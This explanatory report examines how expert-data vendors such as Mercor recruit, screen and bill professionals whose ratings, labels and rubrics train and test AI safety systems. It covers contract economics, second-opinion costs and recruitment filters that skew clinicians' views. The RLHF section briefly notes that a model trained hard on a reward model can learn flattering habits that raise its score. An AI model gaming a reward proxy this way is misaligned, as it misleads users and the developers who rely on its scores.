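# How companies that sell expert data shape the judgments used in AI safety systems

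## How an expert's judgment becomes part of a safety system

Companies that build AI models buy large amounts of human judgment to train and test them. For example, a psychiatrist compares two chatbot replies to a suicidal teenager and marks the better one, or a lawyer writes out what a sound answer about an eviction has to contain. An *expert judgment* is a rating, ranking, label, written answer or scoring criterion from someone hired for their professional knowledge. Some of these judgments go into *safety systems*, which are any parts of a model or its surroundings meant to prevent harm. They include the refusals and careful responses a chatbot learns in training, filters that block dangerous text, and tests of how a model behaves in a crisis.

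*Developers*, the companies and institutes that build or test AI models, often buy professionals' judgments from an *expert-data vendor* (or vendor), which recruits and pays the professionals. Vendors call the developer the client. The main vendors are Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake, Turing and micro1. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), and it supplies them with tens of thousands of part-time contractors, including doctors, lawyers and social workers. The vendor and client together decide whom to ask, what to ask and which answers to keep, so they have some control over what a finished safety system treats as dangerous.

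### From cheap labels to hired professionals

The trade began with work that almost anyone could do. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) traces it to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site where thousands of people labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies, and then to Scale AI, whose workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for self-driving cars. Early safety work was also poorly paid. Perrigo's TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), found that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of text passages to the outsourcing firm Sama, whose Kenyan staff took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

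As chatbots improved, developers needed raters with more expertise. Once a model could produce a plausible paragraph about drug doses, the person rating it had to know some medicine. Surge AI grew by recruiting more selectively than its rivals and paying around $30 an hour. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, then a heavily automated staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers. When the engineers complained about missed pay, Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody bypassed Scale to work with AI developers directly. Turing and micro1 also started in staffing. Handshake, a careers network for students and graduates, opened its data business in early 2025, and demand tripled that June after Meta took a 49 percent stake in Scale and rival developers moved their orders elsewhere. Pay also rose, and by October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers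 $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Developers still buy the older, simpler kinds of data.

These figures cover all kinds of expert data. The Verge reported that software engineering, finance and consulting were the fields in greatest demand in late 2025, so safety work is probably a small part of the business. Reporters' findings about data from coders and consultants may well apply to safety data too, because at least some vendors supply both, but applying each one requires separate evidence.

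### Four routes

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that very different safety tools all assume that human judgments, suitably combined, are a valid signal of what an AI system should do. But each tool uses those judgments differently and loses different things in the process.

Ratings enter a safety system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to answer users' questions. Second, people compare responses, and the developer uses their preferences to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses. For a message about self-harm, it might give 2.1 to a reply that asks about immediate danger and 0.4 to one that changes the subject. Third, the language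 model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well.

A common form of reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If response A scores *d* points more than response B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A gap of zero gives 50 percent, and the gap of 1.7 in the example gives about 85 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. Suppose three psychiatrists compare the same two replies and two choose A. If the developer trains on all three votes, the best-fitting gap is about 0.7, which predicts a two-in-three chance that a rater prefers A. If someone has already reduced the votes to a single verdict for A, nothing in that comparison limits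 the gap, so training keeps widening it. The calculation leaves out the psychiatrists' reasons in both cases. Lambert calls the resulting score at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model trained hard to raise it can learn superficial habits that do so, such as telling users that they have made an excellent point.

Labels enter a safety system more directly. A *safety classifier* is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs or outputs into safe and unsafe. For example, one might flag a message that hints at suicide before the chatbot replies. Around three dozen Sama workers, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, labelled passages that OpenAI used to build such a classifier. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT to catch toxic text before it reached the user, and the work also helped OpenAI clean the training data of later models. Even passages that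 fit no category well need a label. Perrigo describes a worker who asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous counted as sexual violence. The document that TIME saw contains no reply. Whoever answers such a question decides what the classifier should treat as unsafe, and that person may not be the labeller.

Clinicians now do work comparable to that of Sama's labellers, who were not hired for professional knowledge. OpenTrain AI's *Mental Health Crisis Prevention Expert for AI Training* (2026), a job listing on a marketplace for AI training work, seeks therapists, psychiatrists and psychologists to design ways of detecting crisis signals in text and to classify written scenarios.

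Experts can also write down what a good response looks like. A *rubric* is a checklist of criteria for scoring a response, such as "asks whether the user is safe right now". A *reference answer* is an ideal response that an expert writes in full, such as the reply a child psychiatrist would want that user to receive. Vendors often call it a golden output. A developer can train a model to imitate reference answers word by word, which teaches it to produce similar text in similar situations. With a rubric, the model writes its own response and earns reward for each criterion it meets. OpenAI has published a medical benchmark that uses rubrics. One of its questions is about an unresponsive neighbour, and a response earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. The rubric for that question has 16 further criteria, and the whole benchmark has nearly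 50,000.

A rubric preserves much more of the expert's reasoning than a bare preference does, but a response earns no credit for a consideration that the rubric leaves out. People who do this work told The Verge that refining one rubric can take ten hours or more, and industry sources said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a single training run. Those figures cover expert data in general, and the number of rubrics that concern safety is not public.

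The last route is through testing, where researchers use expert ratings to check an *automated judge*, a language model that scores responses by a rubric. For example, the judge might mark the criterion "refers the user to a crisis line" as met, partly met or missed in a long conversation. Developers and researchers want such judges because clinicians cannot read every conversation in a large test.

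*SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbot safety in adolescents' mental health conversations. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 simulated conversations, three clinicians to each, without knowing which chatbot had written the replies or what their colleagues thought. They recorded their ratings before seeing the automated result. The researchers then compared two candidates for the automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 658 pairings of a conversation with a criterion. At least two clinicians agreed on 612 of these. Sonnet matched that majority 91 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 89 percent, so the researchers chose Sonnet. The other 46 pairings could not be used to compare the candidates because they had no majority rating.

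The 91 percent is less impressive than it looks because most pairings concerned only whether a criterion applied. When one did apply, the judge also had to decide how well the chatbot had done. Its agreement with the clinicians' majority on that question was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This figure is based on 58 pairings.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger check. Twenty-seven clinicians supplied 488 ratings of single chatbot turns, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same item. The judge did nearly perfectly on conversations the researchers had curated as known high or low risk, which suggests that clear cases are easy for it. On single turns it was about as good as a second clinician, which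 is a modest standard because the clinicians agreed only loosely with each other.

### A listing for child and adolescent mental health advisers

In mid-2026 Mercor advertised for clinicians to work on a test of this type. Mercor's *Child & Adolescent Mental Health Clinical Advisor (AI Safety Benchmark Project)* concerns a benchmark of how AI companion chatbots respond to adolescents with mental health problems. Advisers write fictional cases, review cases for realism and developmental fit, and help to develop the rubrics. They also rate a subset of AI-generated conversations "to calibrate automated evaluation systems", which is the fourth route almost word for word. The project covers three areas of risk:

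- suicide and self-harm, including whether the chatbot recognises risk and refers the user to crisis help;
- medical and therapeutic impersonation, where a chatbot diagnoses, recommends treatment or discourages professional care;
- parasocial attachment, such as claims of consciousness, or steering a teenager away from trusted relationships.

Applicants need an MD, DO, PhD, PsyD or equivalent in psychiatry, psychology or a related field, and clinical or research experience with children and adolescents. They also need expertise in at least one listed specialty, such as suicide prevention. They must be in the United States, and Mercor cannot take people on H-1B visas or on the work extension for foreign science graduates. They would work as independent contractors for roughly 10 to 15 hours a week, at $80 to $150 an hour. Mercor identifies the client only as "a leading AI research organisation",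 so applicants cannot tell whether it is an independent institute or a company that sells its own chatbot.

Several decisions about whose judgment counts are made before any adviser starts rating. The most visible is the *recruitment filter*, meaning any rule or step that determines which experts a project admits. Mercor accepts research experience in place of clinical practice and does not list a licence among its requirements. In June 2026, OpenTrain AI advertised overlapping work at $50 to $90 an hour for licensed clinicians anywhere in the world with at least five years of direct practice. A crisis psychologist in Nairobi with ten years' practice could apply for the OpenTrain job but not the Mercor one, while an American academic who studies adolescent suicide but has never treated a patient could apply only for Mercor's. The two projects will therefore collect judgments from different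 people, though either person might be the better judge of a given conversation.

The choice of risk areas is another such decision. The three areas were already set when Mercor posted the job, and eating disorders, which OpenTrain AI includes, are not named among them. An adviser who thinks another risk is more serious can presumably say so, since the role includes advising on best practice, but Mercor does not say who would decide.

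Later decisions are harder to see from outside. Advisers "help develop and refine" the rubrics, so someone else may decide the final wording. Someone also chooses which conversations the advisers rate and the *aggregation* rule that turns several ratings into one label. *SAFE-Teen*, for example, compared its judges with the clinicians' majority. Mercor reserves the right to extend, shorten or end a project depending on "needs and performance", so someone must decide what counts as good performance by a psychiatrist. It is unclear from the listing whether the vendor or the client makes each of these choices.

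### Where safety work relies on hired experts

Mental health has the best public documentation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour became 65 to 80 percent less common after it worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the updated model to October 3 of that year. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, the percentages are based on expert review and on taxonomies, OpenAI's internal guides to ideal and undesired behaviour. They measure progress towards a standard that OpenAI adopted, not harm to users. The clinicians came from OpenAI's own network, so a developer can evidently hire many experts without using one of the big vendors.

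Specialist firms sell this expertise too. One is Mpathic, the subject of Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). It uses licensed clinicians to write scenarios for a safety benchmark in which trained psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots. Leading developers also pay Mpathic to improve their models' behaviour in high-risk conversations.

In child safety, *SAFE-Teen* and the Mercor project both depend on clinicians, though both deal with the part of the field that overlaps with mental health. The evidence for biology and cybersecurity is thinner and secondhand. Sacra, an investment-research firm, describes a testing service at Scale AI in which generalist red teamers tried to provoke bad behaviour from a model, then passed the hard cases to specialists in fields including biology and cybersecurity. The evidence for chemistry is weaker still, because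 The Verge lists it among the subjects in demand for training data but doesn't link that demand to safety work.

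## What developers buy and what vendors are paid for

Developers and vendors agree in advance how many ratings of chatbot replies the developer will get, from what kind of expert, such as psychiatrists, and by when. Outsiders rarely see these contracts. Many vendors won't name their clients, and according to Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, the experts often don't know whose model they are improving. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, is one of the few people to have described the trade from the buyer's side. He worked on a team at the AI company Hugging Face that commissioned this kind of data.

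### The contract

In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000. The vendor delivers the data in several batches, and the developer throws away much of the work from the early ones, when the two sides are still narrowing down their goals and methods.

Suppose a developer orders 10,000 comparisons of chatbot replies to users in distress. The contract can fix the number of comparisons, the experts' qualifications, the delivery date of each batch and a test for accepting it. For example, the developer's staff might recheck 200 comparisons from each batch and accept the batch if they agree with at least 170. Specifying what makes one reply to a suicidal teenager better than another is much harder. Lambert says the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions after they sign, and those instructions normally stay inside the developer's company.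 OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy.

A developer and a vendor can agree on price and quantity before they agree on what a good judgment is. An expert whose ratings are in a discarded batch may have judged badly, or may have followed an instruction that the developer later changed, so an outsider could learn little about the quality of a vendor's experts even from its rejection rate.

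It also matters whether a vendor charges by the hour or by the item. Mercor mainly bills clients by the hour, at a mark-up on what it pays the expert, according to the investment researchers at Contrary Research. Unless the contract says otherwise, the developer then pays for the expert's time even if it discards the result. Lambert's remark that buyers spend millions and waste part of it suggests that they do bear some of this cost. Other data is sold by the item. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data companies, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour. A vendor with a fixed price per item earns more when its workers hurry. Hourly billing removes that incentive, but the vendor still has to meet deadlines to win the next order, and these can be short. Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs the vendor Invisible Technologies, told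 Fast Company Middle East that clients may want 50 computational biologists overnight and usable data within a week.

Fitzpatrick also said that AI companies often buy data from several vendors and compare the results. The simplest way is to have staff read a sample from each vendor. A more informative method is an ablation, in which the developer trains a model with and without a batch of data and gives both versions the same tests. Huxiu reports that developers now run ablations, calculate the return on each purchase and blacklist vendors whose data is poor.

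Lambert says that vendors have a limited supply of experts and favour customers with big budgets and well-known names, so a university group that wants a safety benchmark may have to accept whichever vendor will take its order.

### Mercor's accounts

Mercor's finances are the best documented in the industry because reporters have seen its internal figures. The Information's July 2026 article *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that, or $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

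Mercor's gross revenue is everything clients pay, including the money it passes on to experts. About two-thirds goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The summary puts Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, at about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030.

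These margins deserve a little caution because 茄子 misreports the 70 percent as year-on-year growth, but they fit the other estimates. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of gross revenue. Contrary Research cites a mark-up of about 35 percent in early 2024, equivalent to a gross margin of 26 percent. At a 33 percent margin, a client would pay about $127 an hour for an expert who earns $85, Mercor's average hourly pay in October 2025.

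In November 2026, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year before. Some of that money went toward buying shares from employees, and Mercor has not disclosed how much was left for the business (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Sacra estimates that gross revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October. At a 33 percent margin, Mercor would keep about $1 billion a year after paying experts, and its valuation is about 20 times that amount.

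A valuation like this puts pressure on Mercor to widen its margin. It could charge more, pay experts less, check their work less, or sell things that take less expert time. Its announced plans mostly involve the last option. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds simulated software where AI agents practise office tasks, and it also sells tests of AI agents to ordinary businesses. It expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Mercor plans to check experts' work less, but a company trying to raise its margin from 33 to 46 percent in a year has a reason to drop checks that clients haven't asked for.

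### What a developer can see

For now, a few developers have a lot of power over Mercor. The Information points out that Mercor's business would be at risk if any of the big AI companies switched to a rival. Mercor therefore has a strong reason to give those companies what they want, or at least the parts of it they can check.

A developer can easily see how quickly a batch arrived and how many judgments it contains. It can ask for the experts' credentials, and if several experts rated the same items, it can calculate how often they agreed. Validity, meaning whether the judgments are right, is much harder to check. For example, psychiatrists' preference for one reply is valid if that reply would be better for a suicidal teenager, but the teenager in a test case is usually fictional, and no one can find out what would have happened next.

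*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a typical preference dataset as recording which response the rater preferred but not what state the rater was in. The usual way of combining labels treats disagreement as random noise around a stable preference. Adding more labels reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove an error that the raters share. If 30 psychiatrists all rate a long conversation too quickly and miss the same hint of suicidal intent, their average rating will also be wrong, and the developer will see 30 qualified people in agreement.

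*VickreyFeedback* (2024) argues that deciding how to build preference datasets is a procurement problem, a kind of problem economists have studied at length. Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality well even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, since a driver whose car now runs may never learn whether it needed the new part. A seller of credence goods gains most by improving what the buyer can see.

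Expert-data vendors are paid for speed, volume, credentials and agreement between experts, and they can improve all of these without making the judgments more valid. Dropping ambiguous cases, for instance, raises agreement and saves time, but it also removes the cases where a developer most needs expert help. Huxiu mentions unconfirmed reports of a cruder method, in which experts lend their names to data that a model generated. These examples show the easiest ways for a vendor to improve on those measures, but they aren't evidence that any particular vendor has cut corners on safety data.

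### The price of a second opinion

A vendor could add a check by having a second expert judge the same task without seeing the first expert's judgment. Mercor's margin gives a rough idea of the cost. Of every $100 in revenue, about $67 goes to experts and $33 is left. If a second expert repeats 20 percent of the tasks at the same pay, the extra cost is 20 percent of $67, or about $13. If the vendor absorbs it, the gross margin falls from 33 to about 20 percent.

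| | Client pays | Experts receive | Vendor keeps | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second judgment | $100 | $67 | $33 | 33% |
| Second judgment on 20% of tasks, vendor pays | $100 | $80 | $20 | 20% |
| Second judgment on 20% of tasks, client pays the usual rate | $120 | $80 | $40 | 33% |

The extra checks would have cost about $82 million if applied to all of Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026. If a vendor with this margin repeated half of its tasks at its own expense, it would make a small loss even before paying its own staff and rent.

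These calculations assume that all of the $67 pays for first judgments. Some of it probably pays for review already, in which case the calculations overstate the cost of reaching 20 percent. They also don't measure how much a second opinion is worth. A second opinion would expose a careless rating, but two experts who learned the same mistaken rule from the same instructions would agree.

The last row of the table shows that if the developer orders the second judgments and pays for them by the hour, the vendor keeps $40 instead of $33, so it has no financial reason to resist them. The vendor's incentive to skip checks is strongest when the developer wants a fixed amount of data at a fixed price and leaves quality control to the vendor. On these figures, a developer that wants better checks can buy them for a 20 percent sample by adding a fifth to its bill.

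### Whether competition rewards good data

Vendors have good reasons to do better than this. A $500,000 contract is small next to what a vendor can earn from a large developer over several years, so passing off bad work would be foolish if the developer is likely to notice. The ablations and blacklists that Huxiu describes suggest that developers often notice. Dissatisfied developers also have plenty of alternatives. They can switch to another vendor, such as Handshake, whose revenue from AI training reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information. They can also hire experts directly, as OpenAI did for its mental health work.

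Big clients have shown that they will leave a vendor. OpenAI and Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta, a competitor, bought a stake in it. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also reports the suspension. But neither vendor lost these clients because of errors in its experts' judgments. A breach or a competitor's stake is visible to everyone, so these cases show that developers punish failures they can see, which is compatible with the pessimistic view.

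Competition probably works better for some subjects than for others. A developer that buys programming tasks can check them by running the code, but mistakes can still persist for a long time. Huxiu notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that human programmers had vetted, and that a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4 percent.

Developers can check coding data by running the code, but they have no equivalent check for mental health data. A developer might train a model on psychiatrists' preferences and then test it with rubrics from other psychiatrists, recruited by the same vendor and working from similar instructions. If both groups share a mistake, a model that has learned the mistake will do well on the test. An ablation would then show that the flawed data had improved the model's score, giving the developer good reason to order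 more.

Safety orders may also be too small for a vendor to worry much about losing them. Mercor doesn't say how many advisers it wanted for the child and adolescent mental health project. Even 20 advisers, each working 15 hours a week at the top rate of $150 an hour, would earn a total of $45,000 a week. The client would pay about $67,000 a week if Mercor's margin were 33 percent. Mercor took in an average of nearly $24 million a week in the first half of 2026. But a client that also buys large amounts of coding data could take all of its business elsewhere if the safety work disappointed it.

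Developers could find out which force is stronger by looking at which vendors they hire again. For example, a developer could give several vendors the same 300 crisis conversations and instructions. A separate panel of clinicians, working without a deadline, would then rate the vendors' judgments without knowing who supplied them. The panel could also be wrong, but not because of the vendors' coaching. If the developer gave its next orders to the vendors that the panel rated highest, even when they were slower or their experts agreed less often, competition would be rewarding validity. If it favored speed and agreement instead, the pessimistic account would be closer to the truth. One trial with a few vendors would prove little, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison over many purchases.

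Developers' records of rejected batches would be a cheaper source of evidence. If developers rejected nearly all of these batches for lateness, formatting or low agreement, and hardly any because a specialist found the judgments clinically wrong, vendors would have learned to fix the first three problems. Developers don't appear to have published either kind of evidence for safety data, and Lambert calls the link between the data they buy and how their models behave "largely unaudited".

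## How recruitment decides whose judgment is asked for

Before a psychologist can rate a chatbot's reply, they have to hear about the job, pass the vendor's screening and accept its terms. Each step removes some people. If those people would have judged differently from the ones who remain, the step changes the developer's data, even if the vendor never considers anyone's opinions.

Suppose child psychologists disagree about what a chatbot should do when a teenager mentions suicide. Thirty percent hold view A, that it should keep talking while steering the teenager towards help, and 70 percent hold view B, that it should give a crisis number and stop. A vendor's screening favours people with free evenings, who happen to be more likely to hold view A. It admits 60 percent of the psychologists with view A but only 30 percent of those with view B. Out of every 1,000 psychologists screened, 180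 with view A and 210 with view B are admitted. View A's share rises from 30 percent of those screened to 46 percent of those admitted, although no one asked the psychologists about their views.

The filter's effect on the mix of views depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates. The odds of view A start at 30 to 70, and the filter multiplies them by 60/30, which gives 60 to 70. A stricter filter that passed 6 percent and 3 percent would produce the same mix. A second, independent filter with the same ratio would double the odds again, to 120 to 70. The effect on the final labels can be larger if the vendor picks three raters at random and uses the majority's label.

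| Filters favouring view A by 2 to 1 | View A's share of the pool | Chance that at least two of three raters hold view A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| One | 46% | 44% |
| Two | 63% | 69% |

Filters that favour different views can also cancel each other out, and a weak filter has little effect. If the pass rates were 33 and 30 percent, view A's share would only rise to 32 percent. A filter's effect therefore depends heavily on how closely the traits a vendor selects for correlate with people's opinions. Mercor's help pages describe its filters in detail but include nothing on how the people it turns away would have judged. The filters' effects on judgments are therefore inferences, except where a study gives some evidence.

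### Hearing about the job

Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, begins with an out-of-work writer, called Katya in the article, who saw a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. The link led to a Mercor page with instructions to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer called Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still out of work, she got a message inviting her to apply to Mercor, and she did.

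Mercor lets people who refer candidates buy job advertisements on LinkedIn, as long as the advertisements don't mention Mercor, so some professionals may dismiss real work as a scam. A psychiatrist with a full list of patients would probably ignore such an advertisement. Other professionals hear about the work from people they trust. One screenwriter told Dzieza that she found Mercor through a link a fellow writer had posted in a Writers Guild Facebook group.

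Someone who refers a new expert receives 20 percent of what that expert earns, up to four times the expert's hourly rate, so the payments stop after 20 hours of work. For a clinician on $150 an hour, the maximum is $600. Mercor's *Know great people?* advertises that referred candidates are ten times more likely to get hired, and its referral rules add that people the referrer has worked with do far better than strangers. That is plausible, since someone who has worked on a ward with a psychiatrist has a good idea of how competent they are.

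But former colleagues have often trained in the same place and followed the same protocols, so a developer learns less when three of them agree about a conversation than when three strangers do. Referrals therefore probably make a pool both more competent and more uniform. Mercor's tenfold figure is about hiring, so it doesn't help measure either effect.

### Credentials and schools of thought

A vendor that requires a degree screens out people who don't know the subject, but the requirement doesn't determine which of the profession's views the remaining people hold. In psychotherapy, for example, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) tries to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, while psychodynamic therapy looks for the feelings and past relationships behind them. Two child psychologists with the same doctorate and ten years' experience each could therefore disagree about a chatbot reply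 that gives an anxious teenager a breathing exercise. The one trained in CBT might rate it highly as a sensible first step, while her psychodynamic colleague might rate it poorly because the chatbot closed off the subject before finding out what the teenager was afraid of.

Mercor names only two therapies in its adolescent mental health listing, CBT and dialectical behaviour therapy, which grew out of CBT. Both are examples within one of six areas of expertise, and a psychodynamic clinician could qualify under another, such as clinical child psychology. But some psychodynamic clinicians may conclude from the listing that the project isn't for them.

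*Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) cites older studies in which annotators' education and experience with the task influenced how they labelled text. These studies support the idea that selecting for credentials changes the data, but they don't show which way it would change when clinicians rate chatbots.

### Country and visa

Some Mercor listings are open to people anywhere Mercor can contract with and pay them, while listings that name a region are open only to people there. The adolescent listing limits which visas applicants can hold, but Mercor accepts students and recent graduates on standard practical-training permission. A foreign psychologist who has just finished a doctorate may therefore be able to join the adolescent project, but a foreign psychiatrist with ten years' experience on an American children's ward can't join on an H-1B.

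Researchers have found links between raters' cultures and what those raters consider unsafe, so these rules may select for opinions even though nobody designed them to.

### The AI interview

For most applicants the next step is a video interview with an AI system, which asks questions about the role, transcribes the interview and evaluates the answers. Mercor says most interviews take about 20 minutes. Applicants need a camera and a microphone, and the interview is in English unless the role calls for another language. Katya found the experience strange but fairly pleasant, and Melvin asked specific questions about her résumé. Mozibox's *My AI Interview Experience for Mercor’s Medical Role* (2025), a first-hand account on a site for physicians, describes the interviewer as efficient and "surprisingly human", if a bit abrupt.

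The interview format probably suits people who speak fluent English and answer quickly. Mercor advises applicants to be succinct and warns them that the interviewer may interrupt a long silence. Some good clinicians think for a while before answering a question about suicide risk, and they may do worse here than with a human colleague. Applicants can retake an interview up to three times, but hiring managers can see how many times they have. Mercor also reuses results for comparable roles, so one interview can affect someone's chances on several projects.

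Mercor calls the interview its "standard and only method" for screening candidates and says it can't offer a phone call or text chat instead. According to an older version of its help site, Mercor offered non-verbal interviews and alternative assessments on request. A person who stammers would do much better under the older policy.

Mercor says that every applicant for a role goes through the same assessment, and that age, gender and ethnicity play no part in it. Using the same process for everyone prevents some kinds of unfairness, but it can still favour people with a particular view. The psychologists in the example all went through the same process, and those with view A were twice as likely to pass. To find out whether its interview has a similar effect, Mercor could ask a random sample of applicants to rate the same ten conversations before being interviewed, then compare the ratings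 of those who passed and those who failed.

### Background checks and monitoring

After making an offer, Mercor has an outside company check the expert's background. Depending on the country and the role, this can include criminal records, professional discipline, lawsuits and news coverage. Experts have to list every address from the last seven years and pay for any documents the checking company needs, which makes the process harder for people who have worked in several countries. Mercor withdraws its offers to experts who fail the check, although they can dispute the result. iMerit, another vendor, turns away anyone who declines its background check.

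These checks are useful because a psychiatrist disciplined for abusing patients shouldn't be writing rubrics on suicide. Lawsuits are a less reliable sign of bad judgment than disciplinary action. A check for malpractice claims could also disadvantage clinicians who take the most dangerous cases, whose judgments would be particularly useful. Mercor says it looks for patterns and considers context, which should reduce this problem.

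Experts must also agree to monitoring. Mercor requires a time-tracking program called Insightful, which may take periodic screenshots and doesn't run on phones, tablets or Chromebooks. A hospital may refuse to let its staff install it on a work computer, and a clinician in private practice may keep patient notes on the only computer they own. An academic, or a clinician between jobs, is less likely to face these problems. People also have reason to hesitate because of a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Contractors filed at least seven class actions against Mercor within a few weeks of the breach (Bindley, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

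Mercor monitors contractors to prevent fraud. Insightful claims that its software saves Mercor up to $9 million a week in payments for work that contractors didn't do. That would be about a third of the roughly $28 million a week that Mercor pays contractors, based on the daily figure in The Star, so this marketing claim deserves some scepticism. A vendor with 30,000 remote contractors clearly needs some protection, but it is unclear how many careful clinicians it loses along with the cheats.

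### Qualification tests

The filters described so far affect judgments indirectly, if at all. A qualification test can select for particular judgments directly. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports such a test. Candidates rated model responses for safety, fairness and other qualities, and only those whose ratings agreed closely enough with expert labels could go on to the real work. These candidates weren't clinicians, but a vendor could test clinicians in the same way.

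Such a test rejects careless people, but it also rejects careful people who disagree with the answer key. For example, a test might have 20 conversations and a pass mark of 16. Fifteen have answers that any competent psychologist would accept, and the other five depend on the dispute between views A and B. If the key follows view A, a careful psychologist who holds view B scores 15 and fails, while a less careful one who holds view A can make four mistakes and still pass. The vendor could avoid this by scoring only the 15 settled conversations, or by accepting either answer to the other five.

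Mercor uses written and multiple-choice assessments, and some of its jobs start with a paid six-hour trial. Whether these favour one side of a professional dispute depends on who writes the answer key, and that might be the client.

### Who has the time

The last filter is the irregular schedule of the work itself. Katya's first project ended after a few days. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. Managers on that project would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and workers rushed to claim them before they ran out. Mercor advises foreign students that it can't guarantee hours and that work can start and stop quickly.

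Many professionals accept these terms because they can't find better work. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) links the growth of this work to a weak job market for professionals. Handshake found in August 2025 that job postings on its careers site had fallen by more than 16 percent in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26 percent. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, including a television writer who had no other income. Futurism mentions an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024.

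None of these people was a clinician, and writers being short of work doesn't mean that child psychiatrists are. The adolescent project is also less demanding than Katya's, because advisers choose their own hours. For 10 to 15 hours of work, they would earn $800 to $2,250 a week. That could appeal to a researcher on a short contract, a retired psychologist or a parent working part-time. A psychiatrist with a long waiting list would have to give up patients or evenings, and many would presumably decline.

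This may not make the ratings worse. A retired psychologist may have forty years of experience and time to read a long conversation carefully, but the busy psychiatrist may have spoken this week to three teenagers who confide in chatbots. A vendor can't tell from its ratings how much difference this makes, because the people who declined didn't provide any. Survey researchers deal with a similar problem by going back to a sample of the people who didn't respond. A vendor could likewise offer 20 busy clinicians a much higher fee to rate a few dozen conversations, then compare their ratings with those it already has.

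### How well background predicts safety ratings

Most research on raters' backgrounds has used crowd workers and looked at country, age, gender and ethnicity. In 2023, Aroyo and colleagues published DICES, an influential early dataset. *SimBench* (2025) describes the larger part of DICES, in which 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation received dozens of ratings, so researchers could compare how different groups judged the same material.

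Later work has confirmed that background matters but suggests that the average effect is small. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) used a smaller part of DICES, with 123 raters and 350 conversations. The raters disagreed a great deal, with an inter-rater reliability (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.24 out of 1. But knowing their age or gender didn't help much to predict how they disagreed, and the link between demographics and ratings was weaker than in the paper's other datasets.

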